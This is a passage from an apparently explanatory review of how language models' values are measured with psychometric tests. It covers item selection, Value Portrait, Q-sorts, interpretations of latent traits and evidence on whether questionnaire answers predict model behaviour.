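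Low discrimination doesn't prove that models agree on an item, so the builder has to check the answers. If nearly all models agree, the item belongs in the consensus set. If they split evenly, asking each model the question several times helps explain the split. Answers that change from run to run suggest an ambiguous question or a model without a settled view. If each model keeps giving the same answer, the item probably measures a real difference that the fitted trait doesn't include, which is a reason to keep it for another scale.

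Filtering can also remove consensus items before calibration. For Value Portrait, Han and colleagues took posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They kept only posts with at least 30 reactions and less than 70% agreement among users. Together with limits on length, these rules reduced 27,766 posts to 287. This makes sense for a study of differences in values, but the remaining posts cannot show whether models share the judgements that nearly everybody agrees on.

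### Choosing items by people's values

Value Portrait selects an item if people's ratings of it have a correlation of at least 0.3 with their own scores on a value, regardless of how well the item separates language models. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o write five different replies to each of 104 requests, which gave 520 items. About 46 people rated each item, and all 681 participants filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire.

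The method showed how unreliable labels can be. The researchers first had GPT-4o write 80 replies, each meant to express a particular value, but only 9 correlated with that value. For a lonely user, the "power" reply suggested joining influential circles, which the researchers found forced. A plain suggestion to get back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues did better, correlating at 0.37 with power. Two older collections, ValueNet and FULCRA, rely on annotators or language models to judge which value a text expresses. In a sample of 20 items from each, one ValueNet label and two FULCRA labels matched the correlations in people.

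These failure rates are probably too high, because with 40 or so raters, an item whose true correlation is exactly 0.3 has only about an even chance of reaching 0.3 in the sample. Noise can also inflate correlations. With 46 raters, an item unrelated to a value has about a 4% chance of showing a correlation above 0.3 in absolute size. Among 5,200 pairs of items and values, 549 had correlations that large, so chance could account for up to about 220 of them. The same suggestion to the lonely user correlated at −0.34 with benevolence, which could reflect either a real relationship or chance.

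Value Portrait's criterion is clearly better for coverage because it keeps items on which people differ, even if all language models answer them alike. The test can therefore show that most models put benevolence, security and self-direction first. Selecting items by how well they discriminate among models would tend to remove the items that show this. Value Portrait also covers the values fairly evenly. Its most frequent value has 3.7 times as many items as its least frequent, compared with 9.8 times in ValueNet and 18.4 times in FULCRA.

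In return, the test is less efficient at telling models apart. A correlation in people also doesn't guarantee that an item measures the same value in a language model. Across models, the items for each value had a Cronbach's α between 0.76 (tradition) and 0.96 (power). This is encouraging, but a habit of rating every reply as similar would also raise α. To limit the effect of such habits, Han and colleagues subtract each model's average rating over all items from its score on each value.

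### Keeping every statement

Some questions about values, such as how a model ranks a broad set of principles, need more than a handful of items. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a Q-sort for this, in which respondents sort statements into columns with a fixed number of places. They wrote 140 moral statements, such as "Rules should apply equally to everyone, regardless of their social status". The nine columns run from −4 to +4, with eight places in each end column and 28 in the middle one. Thirty-five people from 22 countries sorted the statements by hand. Twelve language models ranked all 140, ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program divided each ranking into the same columns.

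In a Q-sort, a statement that every model puts at the top is still useful. It takes one of the eight places in the top column, so it shows what the models put above everything else, and removing it would move another statement into that column. Like other ipsative scores, however, the sort shows a model's priorities but not whether it cares strongly about any of them.

The human sorts produced three viewpoints, which the researchers call empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. The models' similarity to this structure was low, at most 0.37 on one measure and 0.18 on another, where 1 is a perfect match. These figures are hard to interpret because the human structure describes how people's viewpoints differ, while each model's structure comes from a PCA of its own ten sorts and so mainly describes how that model varies from run to run. Two Qwen3 models gave the same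 order every time and so got no score, although a model with a firm order ought to be the easiest to compare.

A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average order with the three human viewpoints and took the best match, which was 0.14 for the median condition and 0.33 at most. Keeping a long list of statements preserves the content, but some of the models' orders are still unstable. When the prompt for GPT-5.1 was rephrased, the correlation between the new and old average orders was only 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature.

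A long test can also leave values out. The researchers assigned each statement to one of 19 values in a finer version of Schwartz's theory, and two experts checked that no region of the circle was missing. Yet 42 of the 140 statements are about concern for the welfare of all people, one is about hedonism, and none are about stimulation, humility or control over resources. Thirteen of the 19 values have fewer than eight statements each, too few for the researchers to report separately. A short test drawn from this pool would have the same gaps, whatever rule the builder used to choose the statements.

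### Shortening a test without narrowing it

The builder can avoid most of these losses by deciding what the test must contain before looking at any discriminations. The simplest safeguard is to set a minimum number of items for each value, and for each topic within a broad value. For tradition, the builder would pick the best item on religion and the best item on family customs, without comparing the two.

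A quota of one item per value is enough for an overall score but not for a profile. In the fictitious pool, a scale of four items with a = 1 gives information of 1.0 and a standard error of 1.0, as large as the spread of the models. To reach a standard error of 0.5 on every value, the builder would need four steep items each for achievement and power and 16 items for each of the other eight values, 136 in total. Someone who can ask only 20 questions should report fewer values, such as one pair of opposites on the circle, instead of ten scores that are mostly noise.

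Expert reviewers have to fill in the quotas. This works better if they assign items to values without seeing the intended labels, then count the items for each value in a table, where an empty row is hard to miss. Reviewers can misjudge what an item measures, as the mismatched labels in ValueNet and FULCRA suggest, so their assignments need to be checked against answers. Messick likewise argues that expert judgement of content is not sufficient evidence of validity. If answers to an item don't correlate with answers to other items for the same value, the reviewers should look at it again before the builder drops it.

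The consensus items go into a separate set that doesn't contribute to θ. The builder gives this set to every new model and publishes the failures. If models begin to disagree on a question in the set, the builder can calibrate that question and move it to the main test.

For each value, such as tradition, the builder should check whether the models that score high on the full test also score high on the short one, using models that played no part in the selection. Comparing the shape of each model's profile is too easy a test, since most models have similar profiles to begin with. To avoid counting the shared items twice, the builder can correlate each short scale with the items left out of it.

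The most direct way to see what was lost is to try to predict the answers to each dropped question from the short test's scores. If models disagree on a question and each answers it consistently, but the scores predict their answers no better than always guessing the most common one, the question measured something that the short test no longer does. Several such questions about one topic are a good reason to put that topic back.

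## Whether language models have the traits that the method assumes

A short test can predict a language model's answers to dropped questions even if nothing in the model corresponds to θ. Fitting the 2PL doesn't show whether anything does, because the software returns a θ for every language model, whatever produced the answers. Researchers can mean at least three things by θ, and each requires something different to be true of a language model.

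### Three readings of θ

On the realist reading, θ is a property of the model that causes its answers. A strong autonomy trait causes a model both to respect the patient's refusal and to help pack for the trek. The property needn't be conscious or sit in one part of the network. But it has to affect the model's answers whenever autonomy is at issue, whether the model is rating a statement or advising a user, and changing it has to change all these answers together.

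On the summary reading, θ compactly describes correlations across models. Sociologists, for example, combine income, education and occupation into one number for social status. A pay rise increases a person's status without being caused by it. For language models, this reading requires only that models giving the counted answer to one item tend to give it to the others, which similar training data alone could explain.

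On the predictive reading, θ is like a credit score. A bank can use a credit score to predict repayment without believing that it measures an inner quality of creditworthiness. A value score would have to predict what models do in tasks outside the test, and do so better than information that is easier to get, such as the developer's name.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that models of this kind need the realist reading. The 2PL's independence assumption, that answers are unrelated once θ is known, shows why. It makes sense if θ causes the answers, but there is no reason to expect it if θ only summarizes them.

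How we interpret θ also affects how a test builder should select items. If θ causes the answers, dropping an item makes the estimate of θ somewhat less precise but doesn't change θ itself. If θ is a summary of the answers, dropping items changes what it summarizes, just as socioeconomic status would be a different quantity without education. If θ is only a forecasting tool, the builder should keep the items that best predict the outcome, even if they have low discrimination, rather than select by item information.

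### Differences between models and variation within one

Calibration uses differences between models, and those differences may not describe how any single model works. Suppose researchers record how often three fictitious models favour autonomy and honesty in four settings. Each cell gives the percentage for autonomy, then for honesty.

| Model | Medicine | Work | Family | Politics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
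| K | 40 / 40 | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 20 | 30 / 30 |
| L | 60 / 60 | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 40 | 50 / 50 |
| M | 80 / 80 | 80 / 60 | 60 / 80 | 60 / 60 | 70 / 70 |

Across the three models, average autonomy and average honesty correlate perfectly, so a single trait seems to explain both. Within each model, the correlation across settings is zero. When model L favours autonomy more than usual in a setting, it is no more likely to favour honesty more than usual there. Pooling all twelve pairs gives a correlation of 0.73, which describes neither the models' averages nor any one model. The single trait correctly describes how K, L and M differ, perhaps because their developers trained both tendencies to the same degree, but this does not show that one mechanism in model L controls both.

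Another psychologist, Peter Molenaar, made this argument about people in 2004. Findings about differences between people carry over to variation within a person only if everyone has the same statistical structure and that structure doesn't change over time. Psychologists can rarely check this, because few people will answer the same questionnaire hundreds of times. Researchers can give a language model the same questionnaire that many times, so they can measure the structure of variation both between models and within one model, and compare the two.

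The 2PL's probabilities are ambiguous in the same way. If a model at θ = 0.5 gives the counted answer with probability 0.68, this could mean that every model at that level gives it in 68% of runs, or that 68% of such models always give it and the rest never do. A response matrix with one answer per model and item looks the same in both cases. At temperature zero the second reading is closer to the truth, and the curve then describes a group of models rather than how any one of them works.

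### Questionnaires and everyday requests

If the realist reading is right, a model's priorities on a questionnaire should reappear when it answers users. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested this on eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The models rated the statements of the PVQ-40 and of its 21-item version, once with the scale running upwards and once downwards. For the comparison with behaviour, the researchers used the real requests and ready-made replies in Value Portrait. They calculated how probable each reply was as the model's own output and scored each value v as

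score(v) = average over requests of [average of log P(reply | request) over the replies tagged with v]

The tags come from Value Portrait's human raters. A model scores high on security if it is likely to write the replies that security-minded people identify with.

| | Questionnaire | Replies to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of the ten values with the PVQ-40 | 0.74 (PVQ-21) | 0.31 |
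| Share of variation between items explained by their value label | 0.53 (0.23 by chance) | 0.04 (0.04 by chance) |
| Models' success in recognizing what an item measures (1 is perfect) | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The first row compares how each model orders the ten values, averaged over the eight models. The 0.74 is a high benchmark because the PVQ-21 is largely a shortened version of the PVQ-40. Even allowing for that, 0.31 is low, and single models ranged from −0.08 to 0.72. The second row shows that the value a questionnaire item measures helps considerably to predict the rating a model gives it, whereas the value a reply expresses does not help predict how likely the model is to write it.

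Song and colleagues found that the questionnaire answers of the people who rated Value Portrait predicted which replies those people identified with. But the value label explained only about 8% of the variation in people's average ratings of the replies, against 2% by chance, so even people's ratings of the replies group only weakly by value.

A structure this weak would be easy to miss in reply probabilities, which also depend on length and wording. A value gets a low score if its replies happen to be long. The researchers repeated the comparison using the average probability per token (the word fragment that a model generates at each step). This corrects for length, but unusual phrasing still lowers a reply's score. The questionnaires still agreed much better with each other than with the replies.

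The 0.31 compares profile shapes, so it doesn't show whether the models' ranking on a single value changes, which is what matters for IRT. In all eight models, hedonism ranked lower and power ranked higher in the reply scores than on the PVQ-40. If those shifts were the same size in every model, the models' ranking on those two values would not change. However, most of the other shifts went in different directions in different models, which would change the models' ranking on those values.

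### Items that reveal what they measure

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because they can tell what the items measure. To test this, they rewrote the PVQ-40 and a 44-item personality questionnaire to hide what the items measured. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The share of variation explained by the labels fell from 0.49 to 0.24 on the personality items, but only from 0.53 to 0.43 on the PVQ-40, where the drop was not statistically significant. The PVQ-40 was a weak test of the explanation, though, because the rewriting hardly disguised the values. The models' recognition score for it fell only from 0.70 to 0.63.

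A model may have a trait even if it recognizes an item's purpose, since people also notice when a question is about tradition. A model that always gives tradition a low rating may have a stable disposition to describe itself that way. Its θ would then measure a real trait, but a narrower one than the label suggests, because the trait would affect how the model describes itself and not the advice it gives.

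Training tests causes more directly than correlation does. If one property causes both the ratings and the replies, training that changes the property should change both in the same way. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Across the ten values on the PVQ-40, the changes in ratings had an average similarity of −0.10 to the changes in replies, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The changes in replies were similar across the four pairs of models (0.78), so noise doesn't explain the mismatch. Instruction tuning may have made certain wordings more probable in all four, which would also make the changes in replies similar. Four pairs is a small sample, but the result is evidence against a single property causing both the ratings and the replies.

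### The same situations in several formats

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, put the same 5,144 situations to language models in several formats. The situations come from Value Portrait, DailyDilemmas, MoralChoice and AIRiskDilemmas, a collection about conflicts in the use of AI. They tested 35 open-weight configurations (models with fixed settings), 15 of them base models. They asked each one to rate ready-made responses one at a time, choose between pairs of them in both orders, and write a free answer, and also gave it the PVQ-40. They then used a scoring model to determine which of Schwartz's values the ready-made responses and the free answers supported.

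| Formats compared | Configurations with usable data | Median rank correlation of the ten values | Configurations with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 17 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Choices and free answers | 23 | 0.50 | 23 |
| Ratings and free answers | 18 | 0.44 | 14 |
| PVQ-40 and free answers | 14 | 0.037 | 8 |

Didenko and colleagues cite the last figure as a sign that questionnaires and free text have almost nothing in common. Chetvergov and colleagues more cautiously call the figure expected, because the PVQ-40 statements differ from the situations in content as well as format. The other three comparisons use the same situations and the same scoring model on both sides, which raises their correlations.

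The content of the situations explains part of the gap. Universalism ranks second on the PVQ-40 and ninth in the free answers, but the scoring model detected it in only 4.5% of those answers, and nearly all of these supported it. The situations seldom gave the models a reason to mention it. The average profiles from the PVQ-40 and the free answers correlate at 0.15. Ranking the values by how favourable the free answers are to them when they come up raises the correlation to 0.26, which is still low, mainly because self-direction comes first on the questionnaire and ninth in this ranking.

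Scoring errors may explain some of the rest. The scoring model found no value in nearly half the free answers. Its results on individual answers correlated at only 0.31 with a second scoring model's, partly because the second model detects whether a value is present, not whether the text supports it. No configuration met the study's coverage requirement for comparing value profiles between formats, so the researchers treat these correlations as descriptive.

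Comparing ratings with choices directly needs no scoring model. In the ten configurations that met all the study's criteria, the models typically chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counted as half. This shows consistency about particular responses, but a model may prefer the same response twice because it is better written. All 17 configurations with enough data also preferred their own free answers to the ready-made ones, and style or detail could also explain this.

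A realist can also look for such traits inside the network. Chetvergov and colleagues trained linear predictors on the models' internal activations at the end of the prompt and tested whether a predictor trained on one collection of situations worked on another. Predictors of ratings transferred well, predictors of the values in free answers transferred modestly, and predictors of choices did slightly worse than a baseline with shuffled labels. If one internal property drove the choices, a predictor trained on one collection should have worked on the others, though a linear predictor could miss the property. Successful transfer wouldn't prove the realist right either, since activations can contain information that doesn't affect the answer. IRT also assumes that all models share the same trait, and Didenko and colleagues point out that work on internal value directions has not shown that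 different models use the same one.

### Evidence in favour of stable values

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues for the realist reading. The researchers sent 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied between runs but clustered around a centre, which the researchers interpret as the model's value system.

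A stable centre is weak evidence of a common cause, because any system with fixed answer probabilities has a stable average over 150,000 queries, even if every answer has a separate cause. The researchers also report that 11 of 21 representative models vary less than the population of any country in the survey. But this compares variation within one model to variation between people, which has different sources.

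In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) examined whether values relate to one another in language models as they do in people. They gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models a 57-item questionnaire based on the 19-value version of Schwartz's theory. Each model answered it 300 times under each of five prompts, and the researchers compared the answers with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. With the plain instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. The closest match came from a prompt that told the model to answer as a person with one particular priority, such as protecting the natural environment. The models then ranked the values similarly to people, and the correlations between the values reproduced the circle in Schwartz's theory.

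The prompt specifies one value and the model fills in the other 18, so the result shows that models can reproduce which values tend to go together in people and can stay in character. Each session put all 57 items in one prompt, so a model could match its answers to its earlier ones. As in other persona studies, the correlations describe differences between characters played by one model, not differences between models.

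The values a model expresses when playing a character may also appear only in its questionnaire answers. Song and colleagues told seven models to act as members of eight demographic groups, such as people over 80 or people on the political right, and compared the resulting changes with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The average similarity was 0.60 for the PVQ-40 questionnaire and −0.03 for the probabilities of replies to everyday requests.

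In the value-conflict study by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, ten models' self-ratings on the PVQ-40 correlated with the GPT-4o judge's scores at 0.874 on average. The researchers present this as a check on the judge, and it does suggest that GPT-4o's assessment of a model's values is similar to the model's own. It does not show that self-ratings match behaviour, because a judge can agree with a model about its questionnaire answers while the model behaves differently elsewhere. Most models also rate universalism high and power low, so a judge that gave every model this pattern of scores would agree fairly well with the self-ratings.

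The study's own results suggest that self-ratings are weak evidence about whether the models have these traits. The models' priorities in concrete conflicts differed from those on the questionnaire, and their profiles were easy to steer. The researchers asked the models to argue for a value, to argue against it, and to decide without a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value's score was highest when the model argued for it and lowest when the model argued against it. The average difference between the two roles was 2.46 points on a six-point scale.

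The realist reading is compatible with easy steering, since a lawyer who argues a client's case still has views of her own. Steering also worked less well on some values. When the prompt invited criticism of a value, every model evaluated six of the ten negatively, but no model evaluated self-direction or universalism negatively. A realist could say that θ describes a model's default under a fixed prompt, and that roles move all models in a similar way. The ranking of models could then stay the same, as it largely did in GYROval.

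### Whether prediction is enough

A buyer who wants to know how a model will advise customers may not care which interpretation is correct, as long as the score predicts the advice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' shortened safety tests predicted the scores of held-out models, but on the same benchmarks the items came from. Nobody appears to have published a comparable short test of values, so it is unknown whether one would predict what new models do on other tasks.

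The nearest attempt is by Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*. They extracted statements expressing values from the free text of 17 models, scored them under four theories of values and used the scores to predict the models' safety ratings. Cultural dimensions from the Values Survey Module (VSM) predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did. Predicted safety was higher for models that scored higher on long-term orientation and lower for models that scored higher on masculinity.

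On the predictive reading, it doesn't matter that nobody can explain why long-term orientation should make a model safer, but the number of models matters a great deal. With 17 models, an ordinary regression on ten random predictors explains about 63% (10/16) of the variance in safety among the models used to fit it. Only forecasts for models left out of the fitting can show that value scores predict safety.

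Didenko and colleagues cite two studies of individual behaviour with discouraging results. Shen and colleagues compared the weight that models gave to values with their ratings of matching actions and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, with some not significant or negative. Kovač and colleagues found correlations below 0.3 between expressed values and behaviour in a donation task. If a correlation of 0.3 held across models, the model with the higher value score would show more of the behaviour in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

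A study of whether the short test predicts behaviour would not be hard to design. The builder would fix the test's questions, give them to new models and measure the models' behaviour on tasks that other people wrote. Predictions based on the test scores would have to be more accurate than a simple baseline, such as the average behaviour of the same developer's earlier models. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and behaviour with 80% probability would take about 85 unrelated models, and detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29.

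Even if questionnaire scores predict a model's behaviour now, they may stop doing so if the two have no common cause. Training a model to give better answers on value questionnaires may change its score without changing its advice. Instruction tuning seems to have had a similar effect in the four pairs of models that Song and colleagues compared. Scores for socially approved traits and values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in only seven of 12 comparisons based on replies to everyday requests. A test builder who relies on prediction alone therefore has to check the scores against behaviour again for each new generation of models, which takes much of the effort that the short test saved.
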